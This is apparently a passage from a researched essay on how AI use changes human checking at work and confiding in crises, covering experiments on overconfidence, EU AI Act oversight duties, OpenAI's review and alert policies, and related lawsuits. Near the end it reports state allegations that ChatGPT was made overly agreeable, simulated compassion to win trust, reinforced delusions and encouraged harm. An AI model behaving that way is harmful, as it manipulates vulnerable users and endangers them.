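Colleagues may think less of people who use AI, which is a drawback of asking everyone to use it openly, even if visible use keeps colleagues involved. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and others did. A 2024 poster by the same researchers, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, describes a hiring task in which people who did not use AI themselves were less likely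 to hire those who did.

*Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that people judged AI users more harshly than those who got help from a colleague. The accountant who asks a chatbot so she won't look forgetful benefits only if her colleague doesn't find out. If he does, she might look worse than if she had asked him.

Workers can be judged less competent for using AI even when their work is no worse. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), engineers reviewed identical code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 percent lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. However, Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that nearly 80 percent of knowledge workers said they were open with managers and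 colleagues about using AI, though people who hide their AI use may also hide it from a survey. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, also found that AI users' reputation for laziness almost disappeared in companies that celebrate using AI.

Hidden AI use weakens a check even when the colleague does read the draft. If she doesn't know that a chatbot supplied the figures, she may assume the author looked them up and check only the argument. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* argues that colleagues find it hard to tell how much effort went into work done with AI, and use their guess to decide whether the person deserves help. An author who discloses using AI might therefore also get a less careful reading.

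People can also ignore good advice from an AI when others can see that they rely on it. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. They switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases when their reliance on it was private. When it was visible, they switched in 26.2 percent of cases and performed worse.

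The results are compatible if people's reactions to being seen using AI depend on who can see them. Participants in Chow and colleagues' study imagined a workspace visible to peers they worked with, while *Barriers to AI Adoption* tested workers' concern about how others would evaluate them. A company that wants colleagues to step in could let teammates see one another's questions to AI but keep those questions out of performance reviews. For this to work, junior staff would have to believe that reviewers weren't looking at the questions.

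### How many more errors get through

An invented example shows how much fewer conversations might matter. Suppose that 5 percent of drafts still contain an error after the author's own review, and that a colleague catches 60 percent of errors when asked to read a draft. The share of drafts that go out with an error is

5% × (1 − share of drafts shown to a colleague × 60%)

If authors show half their drafts to a colleague, 3.5 percent of drafts go out with an error. If they show only 30 percent, the rate is 4.1 percent. That is 41 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 35, or about one-sixth more. A team might never notice the six extra errors, though one of them could be expensive.

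AI could make up for the loss by catching errors itself. If it found 15 percent of the errors that authors now miss, the number left in 1,000 drafts would fall from 50 to about 43, and roughly 35 would go uncaught even with the less frequent readings. A good model can probably do better than that on spelling and arithmetic. It is less likely to catch an outdated client name if the client changed it last week, unless someone has given it that information.

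The formula also assumes that authors choose at random which drafts to ask about. In practice, they are more likely to ask about drafts that worry them, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they worry about the right ones.

| Drafts shown to a colleague, out of 1,000 | Drafts with errors among them | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, at random | 25 | 15 | 35 |
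| 300, at random | 15 | 9 | 41 |
| 300, when authors sense most problems | 25 | 15 | 35 |
| 300, when authors feel sure of their worst drafts | 5 | 3 | 47 |

Authors who sense which drafts need help can ask for it 200 fewer times without letting more errors through. If AI makes them feel sure of the wrong drafts, 12 extra errors get through instead of six.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Experiments give some reason to expect that people who get AI advice will be overconfident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) asked 3,132 people six obscure questions about films, such as what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI they used would almost always get wrong.

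In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could ask AI declined 6 percent. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. A later experiment with 843 people also tested whether money would make them more careful. Some gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. The last column below is calculated by subtraction.

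| | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, the average participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for the average participant without it. Saying "I don't know" every time would have cost nothing. But the money made people consult AI less often and reject more of its wrong answers, so they could still use their own judgment when they had a reason to.

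In another experiment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, with no money at stake in either condition. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this wasn't sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong, but participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot is usually right has good reason to trust it on a film question, and nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when AI advice is mostly correct. Also, nothing more than a few cents depended on the answers.

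At work, people often ask a colleague because they are unsure. An accountant who doesn't know how to treat a deposit may ask despite her embarrassment. If a fluent AI answer makes her sure, she sees no need for help, so J no longer matters. The experiments did not offer participants a colleague, so they cannot show how many would have asked one, but they do suggest that the worst row of the error example is possible.

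Chow and colleagues speculate that people used to AI may also become impatient with a colleague who admits not knowing. That would be a loss, because the author can learn from such an admission that the problem needs more work or a different expert.

### What the law requires of a human overseer

If people talk informally with colleagues less often, required reviews could catch the mistakes those colleagues would have noticed. In the Philippine hiring experiment, recruiters still decided on every applicant the AI interviewed. The bank also requires a loan officer to sign each refusal.

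Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Depending on the circumstances, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

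These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit and hiring, but the Digital Omnibus amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had taken effect.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output, and it generally does not require the overseer to consult anyone, so one officer can be enough for a loan refusal. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule in areas such as policing and border control.

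### Whether required review can make up the difference

A bank officer who sees the software's recommendation before forming a view may lean on it too much. In Marcoccia and colleagues' last experiment, AI advice appeared automatically with each question, much as it does for her. Even with money at stake, participants declined to answer only 7 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent without AI. Knowing about automation bias may not prevent it. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people held accountable for accuracy relied less on automated aids and accepted fewer of the aids' mistakes. So the bank might do better to audit a sample of the officer's decisions than to remind her to be careful.

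Reviewers can also defer too little. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, people who had committed to an answer switched to the AI's recommendation less than a third of the time, even in private. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a decision-maker who rejects correct advice for fear of looking unskilled. In the model, people find it easier to accept that they missed something than that they misjudged it. For example, a loan officer may readily agree when software flags an unpaid debt she overlooked. She may find it harder to defer when the software weighs an employment gap differently than she did, because she would have to concede that its judgment is better than hers.

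Li and colleagues also find that explanations can discourage further checks. When the software shows the facts behind its recommendation, the officer can see whether it seems sensible, so she has less reason to gather more evidence, for example by consulting a colleague. If she sees only the recommendation, she may investigate more. This result comes from a mathematical model of a perfectly rational decision-maker, not from observations of loan officers. Still, it suggests that software designed to help one person oversee it could reduce the number of people who think about a case. Withholding explanations has a drawback too, since an officer who cannot see the reasons may have trouble explaining a refusal.

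Suppose every draft in the error example goes to a required reviewer, who catches 60 percent of the remaining errors. When authors show half their drafts to colleagues, 35 errors per 1,000 drafts reach the reviewer and she misses 14. When they show only 30 percent, 41 reach her and she misses about 16. Required review therefore catches most of the additional errors, as long as the reviewer stays as careful as before.

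But if she too takes puzzling cases to a chatbot instead of a colleague, her catch rate might fall from 60 to 50 percent, and about 20 errors would get past her, up from the original 14. A required review can therefore continue while its quality falls, particularly if reviewers and authors consult the same model and it makes the same mistake for both.

### Fewer interruptions

Some of the conversations that AI replaces were probably a waste of time. Chow and colleagues suggest that using AI for routine questions could reduce "collaborative overload", in which people are exhausted by requests for help. A colleague who no longer has to explain the expenses form may have more patience for questions about a contract. Zhao notes that mentors may welcome getting fewer simple questions but feel undervalued when people take harder ones to AI instead. AI could also lead people to seek one another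 out. Chow and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues in which employees who frequently used AI were lonelier, and their greater need for company led them to help colleagues more.

In the error example, if authors choose drafts at random and show a rested colleague 30 percent of them instead of 50, she would have to catch every error she sees, instead of 60 percent, to keep the total at 35. Extra attention alone is very unlikely to achieve that. But if it raised her catch rate to 75 percent, authors could reach the same total by showing her 20 of the 50 drafts with errors, five more than they would show by chance. Fewer interruptions can therefore improve checking when authors are at least somewhat good at picking the drafts that need attention.

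The employee at Anthropic who still takes the crucial 20 percent to his team believes he can tell which 20 percent is crucial. The film experiments suggest that people may be less able to tell when AI sounds sure. A company could test this by planting harmless errors in the source material for some drafts, then comparing teams that ask AI privately with teams that ask it where colleagues can see. Detecting a rise from 3.5 to 4.1 percent among ordinary drafts would take about 16,000 drafts in each group. If each test draft had one planted error, about 200 drafts per group could be enough to detect a fall from 30 to 18 percent in the share of planted errors that colleagues catch. Someone would have to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that remained before the drafts went to a client.

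Even good judgment about which questions matter would not have helped the accountant, because her question about deposits was trivial and she didn't know about the wrong file. If a team sends all its routine questions to AI, its members would need other occasions to look at each other's work, such as Anthropic's lunches or having a colleague read a few drafts picked at random.

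## Who notices when someone confides in a machine

Friends cannot inspect each other's worries the way a team can have colleagues read a few drafts at random. They find out when somebody tells them or they notice a change. The student who stopped going to lectures told a chatbot instead of her friend. If she gets worse over the winter, the company behind the chatbot may be the only other party that could know why.

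### What a confidant can notice and do

If she had told her friend in October, the friend might have worried in November when she stopped coming to dinner. The friend could have knocked on her door, phoned her mother or gone with her to the counsellor. A chatbot receives only what she types, and it cannot check on her if she stops typing.

Chatbots may be getting better at noticing, though. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes work to help ChatGPT recognise warning signs across long conversations, because a message that looks harmless on its own can be part of a worrying pattern. Someone who writes to ChatGPT every night may reveal more to it than to a friend she sees on Fridays. Friends also miss signs, or promise to keep secrets they shouldn't, and the law rarely requires them to act.

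Some professionals do have to act, including therapists in California, whose duty followed a killing in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman the psychologist could have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten.

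A California therapist who hears a serious threat of violence against an identifiable person can meet the duty to warn by making reasonable efforts to tell both that person and the police. California also requires therapists, doctors, teachers and many others who reasonably suspect child abuse to phone the authorities immediately and send a written report within 36 hours. The duty to warn does not cover patients who threaten only themselves, but therapists still owe them reasonable care, and authorised professionals can have someone held for assessment for up to 72 hours. The Elon respondent who hid suicidal thoughts from a therapist feared this kind of forced stay.

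These duties apply to people in particular jobs, not to chatbots. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. It does not require operators to tell anyone else.

### Candour and monitoring

When the California court created the therapists' duty, Justice William Clark objected that patients would stop confiding dangerous thoughts, and that more of them would go untreated and become violent. The economist Griffin Edwards later tested this by comparing American states that adopted such duties at different times. In a 2014 paper in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, he estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5 percent. Other changes in those states could have affected the result, and a patient in therapy differs from someone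 typing at home. Still, the estimate suggests that a duty to report can do more harm than good if people who know about it keep quiet.

The same conflict arises with chatbots, perhaps more sharply, because some people choose them so that no person will hear what they say. Gratch and colleagues found that people fear judgment more when they believe a human is watching, so a company that announces human review may lose some of the disclosures it hoped to review.

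Reviewing conversations secretly would avoid that loss, but only by exploiting users' false belief that they are alone. The mother who shouts at her children might never have typed her question if she had known a stranger could read it. If she found out later, she might stop asking anyone. Users also can't object to a reviewer's mistake if they don't know that anyone made a decision about them.

Researchers at Data & Society interviewed people who used chatbots for emotional support. Some knew little about what happened to their data but worried about it, while others knew a good deal and were fairly unconcerned. One said, "There's nothing I can do about it." Telling users that their chats are reviewed would probably make people this resigned only slightly less candid. It would have a larger effect on those who believe their chats are private and would be ashamed for anyone to see them.

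### Four ways to handle signs of danger

A company could keep people out of conversations altogether, or involve them in one of several ways.

| Approach | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | Users can speak freely, and their belief that no employee is reading is true | Nobody can step in if the user does not seek help |
| Human review of any conversation, with users told | Reviewers may catch what software misses | Users hide more, and strangers read many harmless confidences |
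| Human review only when software detects danger | Most conversations stay unread | Software misses vague or joking hints, and users may learn which words to avoid |
| An alert to someone the user chose in advance | The person alerted knows the user and can visit or phone | It helps only people who have somebody suitable and sign up |

Even accurate software would raise many false alarms if it selected conversations for human review based on signs of danger, because danger is rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's active users, or 1,500 in every million, showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If software detected 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged one in 200 of everyone else, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 5,000 by mistake for every million users. Human reviewers could dismiss most of the false alarms, but only by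 reading the private conversations of thousands of people who were not in danger.

Reviewing them all would also take a large staff. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.15 percent of them is 1.2 million people a week, or about 7,000 an hour. If each case took five minutes, the company would need roughly 600 reviewers on duty day and night, not counting false alarms.

### What OpenAI does

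OpenAI combines the last two approaches. Under its April 2026 policy, software scans users' content and behaviour, and trained staff assess the accounts or conversations it flags. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for deeper investigation or ban the user. When a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

In 2025, OpenAI said only that it "may refer" an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, as quoted by Futurism. The newer policy is firmer and allows for users who never mention a target, a weapon or a time. Futurism also asked how OpenAI would find a user's location, and how it would stop someone from impersonating an enemy and typing threats to get police to raid the enemy's home.

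OpenAI treats danger to oneself differently. The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025) reported that the company directed suicidal users to helplines and, to protect their privacy, did not refer them to the police. This makes it easier for people like the Elon respondent to be honest. But parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if software and reviewers detect acute distress. They learn what they need to keep the teenager safe, but cannot read the conversations.

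Since May 2026, adults who use ChatGPT have also been able to name one adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If the software later detects serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without quotations from the chat.

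This avoids much of the deception in secret review, because the user agreed to the alert and learns that one may be sent. It is less useful if someone signs up while feeling well, then removes the contact or uses another chatbot on a bad day. The mother who shouts at her children might also be unwilling to name a contact, because an alert would reveal that she had been confiding in a machine.

Users get weaker promises about other kinds of review. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, says that the company monitors activity with software and staff, and that it "may" notify a user after acting against an account. The April policy on violence doesn't promise to tell users that OpenAI has reported them to the police. Not telling them makes sense when a warning might hasten an attack, but it leaves a user who was only writing fiction with no chance to explain before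 the police arrive. Both policies are public, but someone confiding in a chatbot probably hasn't read them.

### Whether the alerts work

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for judging that number. With 800 million weekly users, it would be about one referral for every four million users. The referrals could have prevented many attacks or none. Judging the policy would require knowing at least how many referrals led police to a real threat, how many led them to somebody harmless, and how many dangerous users OpenAI reviewed but did not report. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

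British Columbia is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. In February 2026 an 18-year-old there shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school. OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025, but the company did not tell the police, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them.

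*B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That may be true, but it is hard to assess in hindsight without knowing how many similar conversations were not followed by violence. British Columbia's attorney general also said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). If the allegations are right, the software and the reviewers both did their jobs, and the check failed when someone had to decide whether to act.

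In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would also intervene earlier in conversations about violence. Its plans include letting ChatGPT end a chat when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Ending the chat could stop the user from getting help with an attack, but it could also end the only conversation in which they were revealing the plan.

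Trusted Contact is newer, and OpenAI published no results when it launched the feature. The company conceded that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". A mistaken alert to a friend does far less harm than a mistaken visit from armed police, so it makes sense to require less certainty before alerting a friend.

### People who turned to AI in a crisis

Evidence on what people do after confiding in a chatbot is limited, but one study asked them directly. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), 53 American adults described a mental health crisis in which they had turned to AI. The researchers recruited them through Mental Health America, a charity, and also interviewed 16 clinicians, advocates and other experts. About two-thirds of the respondents had used ChatGPT. Many were in distress after a quarrel or a loss, and four were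 actively suicidal.

Among respondents, 33 percent turned to AI because they feared judgment, 26 percent because they did not want to burden anyone, and 32 percent because they had no access to a professional or a friend at that moment. Some in the last group had a regular therapist but could not reach them at night. Respondents as a group rated friends and family as fairly available, but the people available were not always suitable. One respondent's only support was her boyfriend, and the crisis was about him. Another was LGBTQ+, had not come out, and lived among people likely to disapprove.

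| What respondents did after talking to AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Used a coping technique the chatbot suggested | 22% |
| Sought professional care | 20% |
| Talked to a friend, relative or other peer | 18% |
| Went to sleep | 16% |
| Called a helpline | 0% |

Thirty-eight percent went on to contact another person after starting with a machine, which is encouraging. One called the chatbot "a life-saving bridge" because it calmed her enough to phone her therapist in the morning. Nobody called a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending it. One respondent found the repeated advice frustrating and went to bed.

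The study cannot show that the chatbot caused any of this. Without it, some respondents might still have phoned their therapist, and some might have phoned sooner. The sample is small, and 79 percent of respondents were satisfied with the conversation, perhaps because people who had a bad experience were less likely to volunteer. Anyone who died in a crisis could not take part. To protect privacy, the researchers did not ask for transcripts, so they relied on respondents' memories.

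### AI as a bridge to a person

Ajmani and colleagues propose that chatbots act as bridges to human help. They think people in crisis are often not ready to follow a referral, so the chatbot should help them become ready. Instead of just giving a phone number, it might say "Let's figure out one person you could reach out to", then help the user plan what to say. It should also reduce the danger of self-harm in the meantime, for example with a breathing exercise. One of the experts suggested asking whether the user has a person or place to go to the next day.

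This requires much less of the user than calling a helpline and leaves the decision to them, so it won't necessarily make them less candid. OpenAI's suggested conversation starters work similarly. But a user can decline every suggestion without anyone else knowing. Ajmani and colleagues accept that a bridge may be unsuitable when someone needs help immediately.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of when adding alerts would be worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 people in danger would confide in a chatbot if no human were watching, and 380 of them (38 percent) would then contact somebody. If the company announces that it will send alerts, fewer people will confide, but the alerts will bring help to some who would not have contacted anyone themselves.

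| Share of the remaining users whom alerts bring to help | Fall in confiding that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14% |
| 25% | 29% |
| 50% | 45% |

If alerts bring only a tenth of these users to help, the gain disappears once one in seven people who would have confided keeps quiet. If alerts bring half of them to help, almost half the confidences could be lost before the result is worse than having no alerts. The calculation counts people who keep quiet as getting no help, although some would tell a friend instead, and it leaves out harm from false alarms. To estimate how many people keep quiet, a company could show some users a more prominent notice about review and compare how often each group mentions self-harm. It would have to tell both groups the truth about review and vary only the notice's prominence.

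Helping someone plan whom to call creates a privacy problem, because the chatbot needs to learn the names of friends, the details of the quarrel and perhaps what happened last time. Ajmani and colleagues warn that crisis records could affect a person's job or benefits, and that suicidal acts are a crime in some countries. They recommend collecting as little data as possible, never training models on these conversations, limiting who can see them and letting users delete them.

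### What a court can obtain

Conversations with a therapist have a legal protection that conversations with a chatbot generally lack. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts cannot compel disclosure of confidential conversations between patients and licensed psychotherapists in the course of treatment. The court reasoned that without this privilege, patients would say less, so much of the evidence sought would never exist. The same reasoning might support a privilege for conversations with chatbots, but the rule does not cover them because a chatbot has no licence.

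In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect material about his defence that a man accused of fraud had prepared with Claude and later passed to his lawyers. Rakoff based this partly on the fact that Claude is not a lawyer and partly on the fact that Anthropic had told users in its terms that it might disclose their data to the authorities. Being honest with users about disclosure may therefore weaken their claim to confidentiality in court.

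OpenAI gives governments user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone, possibly the user, faces death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). Deleting a chat does not always remove it. For several months in 2025, a court hearing the New York Times' copyright case required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted.

A man who tells a chatbot about an affair may have less protection in his divorce than if he had told a therapist. Telling a friend would not usually have protected him either, since a court can call the friend to testify. But the chatbot's record contains every word of the conversation, which a friend would remember only imperfectly.

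### The states' suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to the product. Florida had sued in June.

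British Columbia accuses OpenAI of failing to warn, while the states argue under consumer protection law that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. The states can therefore win without a court deciding that a chatbot company has the same duties as a therapist to its users or their possible victims. A ruling for the states could still change how a chatbot handles a confession, because they object to its agreeableness and apparent sympathy, which are among the qualities that make people willing to confide.

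OpenAI responded that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The courts have not yet tested the allegations.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, along with the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. More than 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors. Users had told characters posing as therapists and physicians about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

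Forty-two attorneys general, including those of five states that had sued OpenAI, asked the court to reject the sale terms. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), they objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data. The company had told users in its own policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

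The data for sale also included the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The scores were meant to help staff notice someone in trouble, but a later owner could use them to identify vulnerable users. A company that monitors for safety therefore has to decide both who may see a warning today and what happens to the record if the company fails.

There was little outside supervision before the auction. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, had asked for an independent privacy ombudsman, but the judge only encouraged the company to consider one. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the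 bidder had offered $10 million and that Character.AI had tried to keep its backer secret. Harrison Dupré (2026) found in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge insisted on a name and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said no accounts or data of users under 18 would transfer, which meets one of the states' main demands. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain high privacy standards, but the announcement includes no specific limits on how the new owner may use or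 resell adults' chats. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.
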